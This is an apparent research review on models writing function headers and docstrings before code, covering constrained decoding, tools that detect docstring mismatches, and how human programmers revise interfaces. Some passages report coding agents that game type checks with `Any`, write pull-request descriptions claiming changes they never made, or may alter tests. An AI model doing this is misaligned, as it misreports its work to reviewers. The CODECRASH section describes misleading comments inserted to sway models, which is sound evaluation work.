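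Biagiola and colleagues say the problem is that the constraint forbids some valid programs. Of 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without the constraint, the constraining software would have rejected 982, or 23%. In their example, a function that counts even and odd palindromes, the model called a helper, `isPalindrome`, that it was going to define later in the file. TypeScript permits this, but the software accepts only names that already exist. After the model wrote `is`, the software steered it to `isNaN`, a built-in test for values that are not numbers. The result compiled but gave wrong answers. In other runs, the model got stuck and repeated itself until it reached the limit.

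This restriction requires the model to declare every helper before anything uses it, so the model cannot base a helper's header on an earlier call. Without the restriction, the model could call `isPalindrome` first and then write a header that matches what the call passes in and expects back.

Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, constrained programs were about as probable under the model as free ones on about three quarters of the tasks, but clearly less probable on 22%. Programs that ran out of time were the least probable. Where both methods gave correct answers, the programs were about equally probable. In the second, training Qwen2.5 to write programs that the software accepts raised its constrained score from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it reached when writing freely. After training, Gemma 2 2B's constrained and free scores were nearly equal, but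 mainly because its free score fell.

The other experiment used TOML, a configuration file format simple enough for a constraint to cover its entire syntax. With complete rules, Gemma 2 2B's exact matches rose from 31.3% to 48.1%, while the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next stayed at 62.5%. The researchers then forbade the space before an equals sign, which doesn't affect a file's meaning, and Qwen3-Coder-Next fell to 1.9%, mostly because it ran out of time. TOML has no function signatures, so this result shows how sensitive models are to an incomplete constraint, but not how a complete type constraint would perform.

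Rules learned from a model's errors can also reject valid code. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) used such rules to block faulty TypeScript, which raised the share of code that compiled for most models. However, one rule rejected valid functions because they began with many spaces or blank lines.

The two sets of results are compatible because Mündler and colleagues constrained only programs that had already failed, while Biagiola and colleagues constrained everything. With current software, it makes sense to let the model write without constraints, run the ordinary compiler on the result, and use constraints, if at all, only on programs that fail to compile.

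### When the signature is the mistake

Even a complete constraint would treat the signature as correct. The software that Mündler and colleagues built doesn't support types defined by the programmer, such as `User`, so take a simpler function that looks up an email address:

```typescript
function findEmail(ids: number[], emails: string[], userId: number): string {
  for (let i = 0; i < ids.length; i++) {
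    if (ids[i] === userId) return emails[i];
  }
```

Suppose the model now realises that the search can fail and that callers need to know. It would like to write `return null`, but the signature declares `string`, and under strict rules `null` is not a `string`. It can't close the function either, because one path doesn't return. It can write `return ""`, an empty piece of text, which compiles and gives callers an address that doesn't exist. (In full TypeScript it could also raise an error, but the paper's core language has no statement for that.)

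The proof that constrained decoding never reaches a dead end relies on the fact, noted by Mündler and colleagues, that the model can always finish a function by returning a fixed value of the declared type. That guarantee is useful if the signature is right, but if the signature is wrong, a visible contradiction becomes a function that matches its declared type and returns a made-up result, so the compiler reports no type error.

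*Generative Compilation*, which shares several authors with the 2025 paper, similarly criticizes constrained decoding because the model gets no information about why a token was blocked and can't revise what it has already written. In its example, a Rust function keeps a reference to the start of a message, deletes that part of the message and then tries to use the reference, which Rust forbids. The best repair is to change the first line so that it copies the text, but the model has already written that line. Constrained decoding can only block the use of the reference and push the model towards some unlikely continuation.

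Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues built an alternative that lets the model redo code it has already written. While the model writes, their system repeatedly fills the gaps in the unfinished program with placeholders that fit any type, then runs the ordinary Rust compiler on the result. If the compiler finds an error that no further code could fix, the system stops the model, shows it the error message and has it start again, up to ten times. The system caught half of the errors within three lines of where they occurred, compared with 89 lines when the compiler checked only finished files.

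Adding this to ordinary compiler feedback reduced the average share of outputs with errors from 20.7% to 13.1%. On changed libraries, Claude Opus 4.8's share of outputs with errors fell from 6.7% to zero, and its share of correct programs rose from 85.0% to 86.7%.

A model that restarts `findEmail` after reading such a message could change the return type to `string | null` before rewriting the loop. The Rust experiments couldn't show whether models do this, because the tasks fixed the signatures and let models change only the bodies. The message might not prompt the change anyway, since "Expected `string`, found `null`" is worded as if the declaration is correct and the body is wrong, and changing one line of the body is a shorter repair.

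### The right type with the wrong behaviour

A function can match its signature and still be useless. Mypy would accept `return users[0]` as the whole body of `find_user`, since the first user on the list is a `User`. Coding agents can also pass the check by declaring `Any` in the signature, which would make mypy accept almost any body. *Do Machine Learning Models Produce TypeScript Types That Type Check?* gives an example in which a model labelled a parameter with TypeScript's general `Function` type, and the compiler then allowed a call with arguments of the wrong type.

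*Compilation Is Not Correctness* measured how often model-written controller programs compiled and how often they behaved correctly. It ran each compiled program through a series of input cycles and compared every output with the correct one. GPT-5.5's programs compiled 96.7% of the time and behaved correctly 84.4% of the time. Across all eight models, the figures were 84.9% and 74.6%.

Some of the tested methods used the compiler's messages to repair code. One of them, adapted from LLM4PLC, an existing system for controller code, raised the share of code that compiled from 84.9% to 90.5%, but it didn't raise the share that behaved correctly, which was 74.4%. The method also changed how the models planned their code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the repairs.

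A reviewer examined 157 programs, written by five of the models, that compiled and ran but gave wrong outputs. The largest group, 43 programs, set the declared outputs incorrectly. Another 25 got the timing or order of calls wrong, for example by using a component before giving it the current inputs, so it worked with the previous cycle's values. Those values had the right type, and only a description of the intended behaviour could have shown they were out of date.

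## Docstrings that describe behaviour the code lacks

Mypy finds the wrong return type in `find_user` in one run, but the false sentence about `KeyError` could stay in the docstring for years. Type checkers don't check docstrings, and even when a search fails, no error message points to this one.

A sentence is also harder to check than a type. `-> User` has one fixed meaning, so a program can compare it with every `return`. To check "Raises KeyError if no user matches", a person or a model has to work out which inputs the sentence covers and what should happen with them, then find out what the body does, and can get either step wrong.

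### Over-promises, mismatches and omissions

*DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2026) sorts mismatches between a function and its documentation into three kinds. The examples in the table are variations on `find_user`.

| Kind | Docstring | Body |
|---|---|---|
| Over-promise: the code lacks the behaviour | "Raises KeyError if no user matches" | never raises an error |
| Direct mismatch: the code does something else | "Return the last user with this id" | returns the first |
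| Under-promise: the documentation leaves something out | nothing about failed searches | returns `None` |

They treat the first two as errors and the third as mostly normal, since documentation is supposed to be shorter than code. A later edit to the function body can produce any of the three, so outdated text isn't a separate kind.

Their example of an over-promise comes from pandas, a Python library for data analysis. According to its docstring, `set_test_mode` keeps track of whether pandas used numexpr, a package for fast arithmetic, and stores a `True` for every successful use. The body only sets a flag, `_TEST_MODE`, and empties a list, `_TEST_RESULT`, without ever storing a `True`. The names suggest that other code in pandas fills the list while the flag is on. In that case the docstring describes the test mode correctly but the function badly, and callers get roughly what they expect.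 The missing `KeyError` in `find_user` is worse, because no other code raises it.

A function in Hoppscotch, a TypeScript project, is documented as returning the highest order index plus one, but the code returns the highest index itself. The function alone doesn't show whether the documentation or the code is wrong.

The first two kinds overlap. `find_user` doesn't raise the error its docstring describes, but it does something specific instead, so another reader could call the fault a direct mismatch. Any count of over-promises therefore depends partly on who classifies the faults.

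### Asking a model to compare

The simplest way to look for such faults is to show a language model the function and its documentation and ask whether they agree. When Xu and colleagues tried ordinary prompts, Llama 3.1 70B flagged at least 90% of functions and GPT-4.1 flagged at least 82%. Many of these reports were about details the documentation had left out.

Their tool, DocPrism, gives the model a form to fill in:

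1. The model summarises the documentation and then the code.
2. For each of the three kinds, it answers yes or no to whether the function has such a fault. If it answers yes, it quotes the relevant passages and explains the problem.
3. An ordinary program deletes everything the model entered under omissions and reports the rest.

The form has a separate list for omissions, which keeps most of them out of the other two lists. On a small set of 52 Python functions, a model told not to report omissions still flagged up to 98% of them, compared with 14% when it used the form.

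The main test covered 1,991 documented functions from 20 popular open-source projects in Python, TypeScript, C++ and Java. DocPrism flagged 337 of them, and the researchers confirmed 211, a precision (the share of reports that are right) of 0.63. They didn't examine the functions that DocPrism passed, so recall (the share of real faults found) can't be calculated for this test. On the 52 Python functions recall was 0.71, but this figure is very rough because the published scores imply that only six or seven of them were faulty. On an older Java dataset, whose faulty examples pair code with documentation from an earlier version, recall was 0.59, though many of that dataset's labels are wrong.

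The 211 confirmed functions are 11% of the total. This is a lower bound on how often documentation in these projects is wrong, since DocPrism will have missed some cases. The 211 functions contained 352 faults, and in 30% of those the documentation described a feature that the code lacked. In Java the share was 48%. Developers wrote these functions in popular, actively maintained projects, so neither the 11% nor the 30% can be used as a rate for model-written code.

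About a third of DocPrism's false alarms arose because the model lacked information about what another function did. One short program has the docstring "Pretty-print the bug information as JSON" and prints the result of `info()`. The model flagged the docstring because it was unclear whether `info()` was related to bugs.

### Judges that trust the comments

A model that doesn't know what a called function does can also miss a real fault. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka et al., 2026) describes a Java method, `startsWithAny`, that tests whether a text begins with any of several others. The method is documented as ignoring case. It is actually case-sensitive, but the comparison happens several calls further down. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1-mini whether there was an inconsistency, it usually answered no. When they asked whether the code and documentation were consistent, it sometimes also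 answered no, and once guessed the right reason.

They repeated both questions on 71 Java methods whose documentation developers later corrected, and on the corrected versions. When asked whether the method and documentation were consistent, the model flagged 67% of the faulty versions but also 58% of the corrected ones. When asked whether there was an inconsistency, it flagged 54% and 42%. Precision was 0.53 for the first question and 0.56 for the second, compared with 0.50 for flagging methods at random.

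One possible reason for such results is that a model reads code in light of the text around it. *CODECRASH* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how strongly false text affects this reading. It used 1,279 questions from two benchmarks, in which the model has to predict the output of a short Python function for a given input. The researchers removed all comments to get a baseline, then inserted false text in one of three forms, none of which changes the function's result: comments that misdescribe the code, messages that the function prints while it runs, and comments with a plausible but wrong hint about the answer.

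The table shows the average effect on 17 models. The first column gives the drop in percentage points when the models answered at once. The second gives that drop as a share of each model's baseline score, and the third gives the share lost when the models worked through the code step by step.

| False text | Drop in points, at once | Relative drop, at once | Relative drop, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
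| Comments | 13.5 | 24% | 15% |
| Printed messages | 13.3 | 24% | 20% |
| Hints | 11.1 | 20% | 6% |

Telling the models to ignore comments hardly helped when they answered directly. On the LiveCodeBench questions, DeepSeek-V3 scored 67.8% without comments, 39.7% with misleading comments, and 41.8% with misleading comments and the instruction to ignore them. The instruction helped more when the model reasoned step by step, raising its score with misleading comments from 70.2% to 82.1%, compared with 92.1% without comments.

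Three reasoning models did better, with one exception. DeepSeek-R1 never lost more than 3.4 points to any kind of false text. The exception was o3-mini, set to reason at length, which answered every LiveCodeBench question correctly at baseline but lost 28 points when the code contained wrong hints.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones are probably much better at tracing short functions. Lam and colleagues also didn't ask the models to judge documentation. But to judge a docstring, a model has to work out what the body does while the docstring is in view. If it lets the docstring shape its reading of the body, it will tend to find that the two agree. The same weakness could spread a docstring's false description to new code. An agent that reads the faulty `find_user` may write a caller that catches `KeyError`, much as models in other experiments wrote bodies to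 suit misleading names.

### Recording what the code does

To avoid this problem, *METAMON* (Lee, An and Yoo, 2025) doesn't show the model the body. It uses EvoSuite, which calls Java methods with many inputs and writes tests that record whatever they return. In one example, the researchers planted a fault in a method that should extract the package name from a class name. For the input "line.separator", the method returns "ine" instead of "line", so the recorded test expects "ine".

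METAMON then prompts GPT-3.5 with the documentation and the test to label the expected result correct, incorrect or undecidable. It does the same for the opposite test, in which the result is anything except "ine". A reliable model should accept one of the two tests and reject the other. METAMON runs each prompt five times and combines the answers into a score between −1 and 1, where a negative score means the documentation and the behaviour disagree.

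Lee and colleagues tested this on 9,482 pairs of documentation and recorded tests from five Java projects. In half of the pairs, the test recorded a planted fault. Precision was 0.72 and recall 0.48. Counting only scores of −0.4 or lower raised precision to 0.93 and cut recall to 0.20. The planted faults are small changes to working code, such as a wrong starting position, and may be easier or harder to find than a missing feature.

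METAMON would probably miss the fault in `find_user`. The recorded test would expect `None` after a failed search, and a good judge would reject it because the docstring specifies a `KeyError`. But the judge should also reject the opposite test, which expects a result other than `None`, because the function shouldn't return anything. The two rejections cancel out to a score of zero. METAMON also misses the reverse fault, where the documentation describes a return value and the code raises an error, because it discards tests that expect an exception.

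### Rebuilding the body from the docstring

*Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (Eghbali, Liu and Pradel, 2026) proposes a much stricter standard, under which documentation is equivalent to a piece of code if a given model can write code with the same behaviour from the documentation and the rest of the file. An over-promise fails this test because the model will implement the extra behaviour. From the docstring of `find_user`, for example, it would write a body that raises `KeyError`. An omission also fails if the model can't guess the missing detail.

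Their tool, Documentary, uses the test to write documentation. A model writes a body from the signature and the current docstring, then compares it with the original body. If they differ, it lists the differences and revises the docstring, for up to five rounds. If the bodies still differ, a last step removes any docstring statements that match nothing in the code.

The researchers tried Documentary with GPT-4.1-nano on 238 functions from 12 Python projects, and used the projects' own tests to check whether each rebuilt body behaved like the original. It did for 53.4% of the functions, compared with 34.0% when the model wrote a docstring in a single attempt. When Documentary declared a docstring equivalent, the tests confirmed this 66.4% of the time, though another part of the paper gives 88.9% for the same model. The paper has no recall figure because the tool writes docstrings and doesn't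 search for faulty ones. The failure rate also doesn't measure how often docstrings over-promise, because a rebuilt body can go wrong through an omission or an ordinary coding mistake.

The method is less suitable for finding missing errors because a model again makes the comparison, and it is told to ignore "all implicit errors and exceptions". It might take that to include the `KeyError`. The method also can't catch a false statement that doesn't affect the rebuilt body. For example, one docstring that Eghbali and colleagues present as equivalent describes a function that reads a list of websites allowed to contact a server. If the setting is missing, the list is empty, which the docstring describes as "allowing all origins". An empty list of permitted sites would normally permit none. A model can still rebuild the empty list from this docstring, so the method misses the error.

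### What running tests adds

CASCADE, the tool that Kiecker and colleagues built, replaces the judge's opinion with the result of running the code:

1. A model reads the documentation, lists the behaviour it describes and writes tests for it.
2. The tool runs the tests on the original code. If all of them pass, it reports nothing.
3. If a test fails, the model writes a new body from the documentation, and the tool runs the tests again.
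4. The tool reports a fault only if at least one test fails on the original and passes on the new body, and no test does the reverse.

For `find_user`, one test would search an empty list and expect a `KeyError`. The original function returns `None`, so it fails the test. A body written from the docstring raises the error and passes, so CASCADE would report the function. Running the code also shows the effects of any functions it calls. In `startsWithAny`, a test with "HELLO World!" and "hell" fails no matter how many calls down the comparison happens. The new body in step 3 guards against bad tests, since a test based on a misreading of the documentation will usually fail on both versions.

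On the 71 faulty methods and their corrected versions, CASCADE found 15 faults and raised 2 false alarms, a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.21. Without steps 3 and 4, it found 41 faults but raised 27 false alarms. Many of the misses came from tests that didn't compile or didn't cover the faulty case.

CASCADE's high precision depends on half of the methods being faulty. If only 100 methods in 1,000 were faulty, it would find about 21 of them and, at its measured false-alarm rate of 3.8%, also report about 34 of the 900 sound ones, so most of its reports would be wrong. In the researchers' own test with one faulty method in ten, precision was 0.39. DocPrism's precision of 0.63 was measured on functions as they occur in real projects, so it may be the better result, although Xu and colleagues judged each report after reading the tool's explanation for it.

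Versions of CASCADE that used an older model found 30 real faults in nine open-source projects, along with 44 false alarms. The researchers considered 13 of the faults serious enough to report, and developers have fixed 10. False alarms remained because the same model writes both the tests and the new body, and it can misread a vague sentence the same way in both.

### Documentation that models wrote

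The datasets behind DocPrism, METAMON and CASCADE all consist of human-written documentation. Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) measured errors in model-written documentation in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*. They removed the comments from 180 public methods in established Java projects and had three models write new ones. At least half of StarCoder's comments contained a false statement, as did about a third of GPT-3's and a fifth of GPT-4's.

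Some of the errors were invented exceptions. In one method, the code returns "not a number" when a parameter is zero or negative, but GPT-3 wrote that the method throws a `MathException`. According to another comment, the code returns `null` for an unknown column, but it actually raises an error.

These models are old, and the researchers chose methods with long original comments, which are probably harder to describe. More importantly, the models could see the finished body, so the errors didn't come from writing the header first. The models misread the code, or guessed about code and intentions they couldn't see. A diffusion model that leaves the docstring until last could make the same mistakes. A model that writes the docstring first has no body to misread and can still write code that matches the description, but it can also fail to do so. The rate of docstrings that describe missing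 behaviour could be higher or lower than a fifth when the docstring is written first.

None of these datasets isolates functions in which a model wrote the docstring before the body. A study of such functions would have to count documented exceptions that the body never raises, documented input checks that it never makes, and complete docstrings above a placeholder such as `pass`. Ordinary tests would expose most placeholders immediately. Missing input checks are more likely to go unnoticed, because many tests use only valid inputs.

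The closest large-scale evidence concerns the descriptions that coding agents write for pull requests, which are code changes proposed to a project's maintainers. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored 23,247 pull requests by simple signs, such as whether a description that mentions tests comes with changes to test files. They found a serious mismatch between description and code in 406 of them (1.7%), with rates ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The score missed 45% of the serious mismatches in a sample that two of the researchers checked by hand, so the true rate may well be higher.

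Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 pull request descriptions that were partly or wholly wrong. The most common fault, at 45.4%, was claiming changes the agent hadn't made. For Copilot the share was 74%. They advise reviewers to check that a pull request isn't empty and to look for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". Such phrases suggest that in some cases the agent described its plan first and never carried it out. Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the badly mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others.

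*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 accepted pull requests by agents with 5,081 by human developers. The agents' descriptions were slightly more similar to the edits on all four measures used. On the measure that compares numerical summaries of the two texts, the averages were 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people. But a description can be similar to an edit and still be inaccurate, since "raises KeyError" and "no longer raises KeyError" use almost the same words. When Gong and colleagues tried a similarity measure of the same general type, it flagged 60% of all pull requests, and only 8% of its reports in the hand-checked sample were right. The comparison with people also leaves out rejected pull requests, which include most of the bad mismatches.

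### Promises never kept and promises later broken

The faulty `find_user` could have come about in two ways. In the first, a model documents the `KeyError` in the docstring, then ends the function with `return None`. In the second, the original body raises the error, so the docstring is correct. Months later, an agent fixing the sign-up form changes the last line to `return None` and the return type to `User | None`, but doesn't update the docstring, which is now wrong.

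Writing the header first can explain only the first case. The second can happen whichever part was written first, and it may be common. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn (2026) found in *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* that 63.2% of 29,669 agent pull requests changed code without changing any documentation file. The share was 55.2% for new features and 77.5% for restructured code. Many of those changes needed no new documentation, and the study has no comparable figure for pull requests written by people. It also can't show whether docstrings were updated, because they are inside code files.

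Agents don't seem to look for mismatches between docstrings and code. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, examined 557 recorded sessions with coding agents and found none in which an agent explicitly checked code against documentation. However, their method didn't cover docstrings, so they may have missed agents comparing a function with its own docstring.

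A project's commit history can help separate the two causes. If the docstring and body already disagreed when they were first committed together, a later commit did not cause the mismatch. But an agent may rewrite a function several times before committing it, and then only a session record shows whether the body ever raised the error. A permanent test that expects the `KeyError` would catch both cases, failing immediately in the first and after the sign-up change in the second, unless the agent also changes the test.

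## How human programmers revise interfaces

A programmer who discovers halfway through writing `find_user` that a search can fail may scroll up and change the return type and the docstring. The finished file doesn't show that they were revised, and most records of programming contain only the versions that someone chose to save, so it is hard to find out how often people revise headers.

### Why design does not run straight from requirements to code

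In *A Rational Design Process* (1986), Parnas and Clements describe the order in which an ideal designer would work. The designer writes down the requirements, divides the program into modules that different people can build, specifies each module's interface, works out which parts depend on which, and plans the inside of each module. Programmers write the code only after these steps. An interface specification lists the functions that other modules may call, their parameters and visible effects, any limits on timing and accuracy, and what should happen when something goes wrong.

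They then argue that nobody has ever built a system this way and that probably nobody will. Two of their seven reasons matter most for headers: people who commission a program seldom know exactly what they want, and even with perfect requirements, designers learn many details only during the implementation. Some of those details force them to go back and change the design. Designers also try to save the work they have already done, which may leave them with a design that nobody would have chosen at the start. A programmer whose `find_user` already has forty callers might keep `-> User` just to avoid changing them.

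Parnas and Clements complain that most requirements documents ignore events such as a failed search and leave the programmer to decide how to handle them. The programmer then decides while writing the body, after the return type has been written.

"A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It" recommends faking an ideal design process by producing the documents it would have produced. If a fact is missing, the designer notes the gap where the fact belongs and continues, expecting that part to change. If a later step exposes a mistake, the designer corrects the document and every later document that depends on it. A marked gap is clearer than a vague declaration like `Any`, because a reader can see that the decision is still open.

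They compare this to mathematics. A first proof is often tortuous, and mathematicians publish a simpler one because readers care about the theorem, not how someone found it. Published programs are similar. Even the small examples in textbooks, they write, show what the author "wishes he had done, not what actually did happen". Models learn from finished code like this.

The paper is itself an example. In an earlier version, Parnas and Clements put the step about dependencies after the design of each module's internals, and in the later version they put it before. Someone who read only the later version would not know that the ideal order had changed. Parnas and Clements do depart from the ideal by recording every alternative they considered and why they rejected it, which few docstrings do.

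This argument is based on experience and includes no counts. Its one example is a requirements document for aircraft software, which testers were still using years after the software went into service. The example supports keeping documents up to date but doesn't show how often a design had to change.

### The order in which people write code

Programmers don't always start at the top of a function. Rist (1989), in *Schema Creation in Programming*, analysed records of programmers at work and found that those who already knew a plan for the problem wrote its parts in roughly the order they appear in the finished program. Those who had to invent the plan started from its central step, which Rist calls the focus, and worked backwards to what that step needed.

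In `find_user`, the focus is probably the comparison `user.id == user_id`. Someone who has never written a search might begin there, realise that the comparison needs a loop, and then that the loop needs a list to run through. The parameters would come after that, and the question of what to return when the loop finds nothing might come last. Someone who has written fifty such functions would start with `def find_user(` and already know that the search can fail. (This is an illustration. Rist studied the parts of a plan, such as inputs and calculations, and not return types.)

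Rist's earlier paper, *Focus and Learning in Program Design* (1986), describes the same thing in novices. They wrote four programs in two sets, and the programs within each set needed the same plan but came with different stories. The novices concentrated on one goal at a time and ignored the rest of the program. They discovered other goals while working out the current one, rather than deriving them from an overall design.

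LaToza (2017), in a course summary of the 1989 paper, explains that experts sketch a high-level plan first, whereas novices have to explore one piece before they realise what the next must be. But according to *A Cognitive Model for Programming*, an overview of this research, even experienced programmers, who know many plans, build a plan statement by statement when a problem is completely new, starting from the key statement.

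If the same distinction applies to language models, writing the header first should do little harm in familiar functions, which have thousands of finished examples in the training data. It should do more harm in functions that a person would have to start from the middle. This is only an analogy, since a model may have a plan for a problem that is new to a particular programmer.

In *Program Structure and Design*, Rist (1995) tried to account for several design strategies with a single model, which he implemented in a system that wrote Pascal programs from English descriptions. The system stores pieces of knowledge, from single lines to whole routines, each with cues about what else it needs. It picks a cue, searches its memory for a matching piece, links the two, and continues from a cue on the new piece. The model treats different design strategies as different orders of visiting the pieces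 of the same structure.

A finished program doesn't reveal which strategy produced it. The system shows that one mechanism can follow several strategies, but not how often people use each. The essay *programming is writing is programming* (2017) notes that fiction writers call the extremes "plotters", who plan the story first, and "pantsers", who draft and see where it goes. It finds both among programmers, and adds that no text is perfect at the first attempt.

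### Edits that never reach the saved history

Most projects keep their code in a version control system, which stores a new version whenever a developer commits changes. To see what happens between commits, Negara, Vakilian and colleagues recorded every edit that 24 Java developers made during 1,652 hours of their normal work (*Is It Dangerous to Use Version Control Histories to Study Source Code*). Thirteen of the developers were students or interns, and eleven worked on open-source projects.

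The researchers divided the edits into small operations, such as adding a statement or changing a variable's type. They counted an operation as lost if a later one overwrote it before the next commit. Among the 15 developers whose commits they could record, 37% of changes were lost. Some of these only undid an earlier change or switched a piece of code off and on again, but 78% were genuine. About 29% of all changes were therefore real revisions that never appeared in the project's history.

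The example they use to explain the problem involves a signature. A developer opens a method (a function that belongs to a class) and changes its first line twice before committing:

```java
int adjust(int v)      // the last committed version
int scale(int v)       // after renaming
float scale(int v)     // after making the result more precise
```

The method's body also changes, with the fixed factor that multiplies its input going from 5 to 4.9 and then to 4.89. The version history contains only the first and last versions, and Negara and colleagues remark that even a person would struggle to recognise them as the same method. If the method had been new, the history would begin with `float scale(int v)`, and the developer would appear to have got the return type right the first time.

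The logs also suggest that this kind of reworking is common. After developers used their editor's automatic tools to restructure methods, for example by renaming them, they changed 58% of those methods again before the commit. Of the changes to a method within an hour, 85% fell within 15 minutes, so much of the revision may be over long before the commit. But these figures combine changes to signatures with changes to bodies, so they show that commits leave out many changes but not how many of those involve signatures.

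A test, like a header, records what the code is supposed to do. In 40% of the cases where a failing test later passed, the developer had changed the tests in the meantime. The share of repairs that depended on such a change may be lower, because the researchers counted any edit in the same package (a group of related files). Still, developers evidently don't always assume that the earlier statement is correct and the code is wrong, which is the assumption behind the wording of type checker messages.

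### Writing the signature first on purpose

Many teachers recommend the order that language models follow. Racket's *The Function Design Recipe*, which comes from the textbook *How to Design Programs*, puts the signature and a statement of purpose before the body. The version that the University of British Columbia teaches, in UBC's *Systematic Program Design Recipes*, has five steps:

1. Write the signature, the purpose and a stub, which is a placeholder for the function.
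2. Write examples of calls and their expected results, in a form that the computer can run as tests.
3. Choose a template, an outline for the body.
4. Write the body.
5. Test and debug until the function is correct.

The purpose statement is in effect a short docstring, so a student who follows the recipe has a complete header before writing any of the body. The second step, writing examples, is the main difference from a model writing straight through. To write examples for `find_user`, a student has to think of calls, and one obvious call passes an id that isn't on the list. The student then has to choose between an error and `None` while the function has no body or callers and changing the return type takes a few keystrokes.

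Other versions of the recipe require more work before the code. Students using the checklist in Northeastern University's *The Design Recipe* check whether their examples cover every case, including edge cases, before they write the code. In a course text from Runestone Academy, students must include any error conditions in the purpose statement. A HumanEval prompt gives a model the signature, docstring and sample calls, so roughly the first two steps of the recipe are already done.

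Racket's page advises students to use the recipe whenever they are stuck. When Rist's programmers were stuck, they abandoned the order of the finished program and worked backwards from the central step. The recipe is meant to change what people do, which is what Rist describes, so the two don't conflict. Students are also free to go back and revise the header, since testing in the last step can expose a mistake in the signature as easily as one in the body. These teaching materials don't measure how often students keep their first signatures.

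Type-driven development is a programming style associated with languages that have very expressive types, such as Idris. The programmer writes the function's type first and leaves holes in the body, and the type checker reports what type of value each hole needs. The programmer then fills the holes one by one, revising the function's type if the body shows that it was wrong or too loose.

With `find_user`, the programmer would write the loop and leave a hole after it. The checker would report that the hole needs a `User`, but no suitable `User` is available there, so the programmer would learn that the return type is too narrow before running the code. The programmer could then change the declared type, whereas a model under type-constrained decoding would have to keep it, as in `findEmail`.

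Parnas and Clements also want interfaces specified before code is written. In their process, the people who will implement a module negotiate its specification with the people who will use it. This brings in some of the callers' knowledge early, which neither a checker nor a set of examples written by the interface's author can do.

### What version histories show

Once code is committed to a shared repository, its function signatures change much less than their bodies. Kim, Whitehead and Bevan (2006), in *Properties of Signature Change Patterns*, followed the functions of seven C projects over roughly four to nine years of history each. To keep track of renamed functions, they compared the names, parameters and calls of new functions with those of old ones.

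| Project | Functions whose signature never changed | Body changes per signature change |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 1.3 web server | 56% | 7.6 |
| Apache 2.0 web server | 57% | 5.95 |
| Apache Portable Runtime | 49% | 3.5 |
| Apache Portable Runtime Utility | 67% | 6.3 |
| CVS | 61% | 14.9 |
| GCC compiler | 92% | 13.2 |
| Subversion | 58% | 6.2 |

In most of these projects, roughly four functions in ten changed signature at some point. Not all of those changes reflect something the programmers learned from the body. In the Portable Runtime, 2,188 of the 4,180 parameter changes were changes to a type's name. Many came from a project-wide renaming in which, for example, `ap_pool_t` became `apr_pool_t`.

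Added parameters more plausibly reflect something the programmer learned while writing the implementation. Across the seven projects, developers added parameters almost twice as often as they removed them. A programmer might add one after discovering that a search needs a database connection, or because a new feature needs a new option, and the counts don't distinguish the two.

Return types changed much less often than parameters. In the four projects for which Kim and colleagues give figures, there were 6 to 14 return type changes for every 100 parameter changes. This may be partly because a function has one return type and often several parameters. Also, the change that `find_user` needs would not alter its signature in C, because a function that returns a pointer to a user can return a null pointer when it finds nobody.

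An earlier study, *Understanding Source Code Evolution Using Abstract Syntax Tree Matching* (Neamtiu, Foster and Hicks, 2005), compared successive versions of C programs and found the same general pattern. Function bodies changed often, but prototypes (C's term for signatures) rarely did. OpenSSH, a program for secure remote logins, was an exception. Over five years, its developers made about four function changes for every function in the final version, and a fair number of those changes affected prototypes. Apache and the file server Vsftpd were much more stable. How much signatures stabilize seems to depend a lot on the project.

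Magalhães, Petrillo and Montandon (2026), in *Type Hints in Python Libraries and Frameworks*, traced 632,404 type hints through the histories of 139 Python projects. Type hints are optional type declarations for parameters, results and variables. Developers never changed or removed 86.6% of the hints, modified 10.0% at least once and removed 4.2% at some point. Some hints were both modified and removed.

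A hint is only part of a signature, so hints can look more stable than the C signatures even if whole signatures change just as often. `find_user` has three hints, one for each parameter and one for the result. If each had an independent 86.6% chance of staying the same, all three would do so about 65% of the time, which is well within the range of the C projects. Hints in one function tend to change together, so the actual share of unchanged signatures should be somewhat higher.

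Parameters accounted for 52% of the changes, return types for 27% and variables for the rest. Developers replaced a simple type such as `User` with a union of types 3,271 times, and with an `Optional` type, an older notation for "this or nothing", 2,999 times. Together, these counts give a rough upper limit on how often developers added a missing `None`, the repair that `find_user` needs, and they equal only about 1% of the hints.

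Many of these changes probably had causes other than a mistake in the original declaration. In one case that Magalhães and colleagues examined, a function in the rq library took a date as `Optional[bytes]`, meaning raw bytes or `None`. The developers changed this to `Union[bytes, str]` when they extended the function to accept ordinary text, and nothing suggests that the old declaration had been wrong. Some other changes alter only the notation. Replacing `Optional[User]` with `User | None` counts as a change, although the two mean the same thing.

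### What the histories leave out

These histories all begin with a saved version, so they omit return types that a programmer tried and dropped before the first commit. Neamtiu and colleagues compared releases, which can be months apart, so they would also miss a signature that changed and changed back between two releases. Magalhães and colleagues acknowledge that squashing, which combines a series of commits into one, also hides intermediate types.

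The procedure for the Python hints has other limitations. As printed in the paper, it starts from hints in the current code and looks for them in earlier versions of the same file. It would therefore miss hints that were permanently removed, perhaps along with a badly designed function. If a function was renamed, its hints would appear to date from the renaming, and any changes made under the old name would be missed. The procedure also counts recent hints as unchanged, even though programmers have had little time to change them.

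Developers also didn't necessarily write the header before the body. Python lets them add type hints to functions that have worked for years, and someone who annotates a finished function can read the correct return type off its `return` statements. A hint added this way has little reason to change later. The 86.6% probably includes many such hints, and the study doesn't separate them from hints that developers wrote before the body, so the figure can't serve as a success rate for declaring types in advance.

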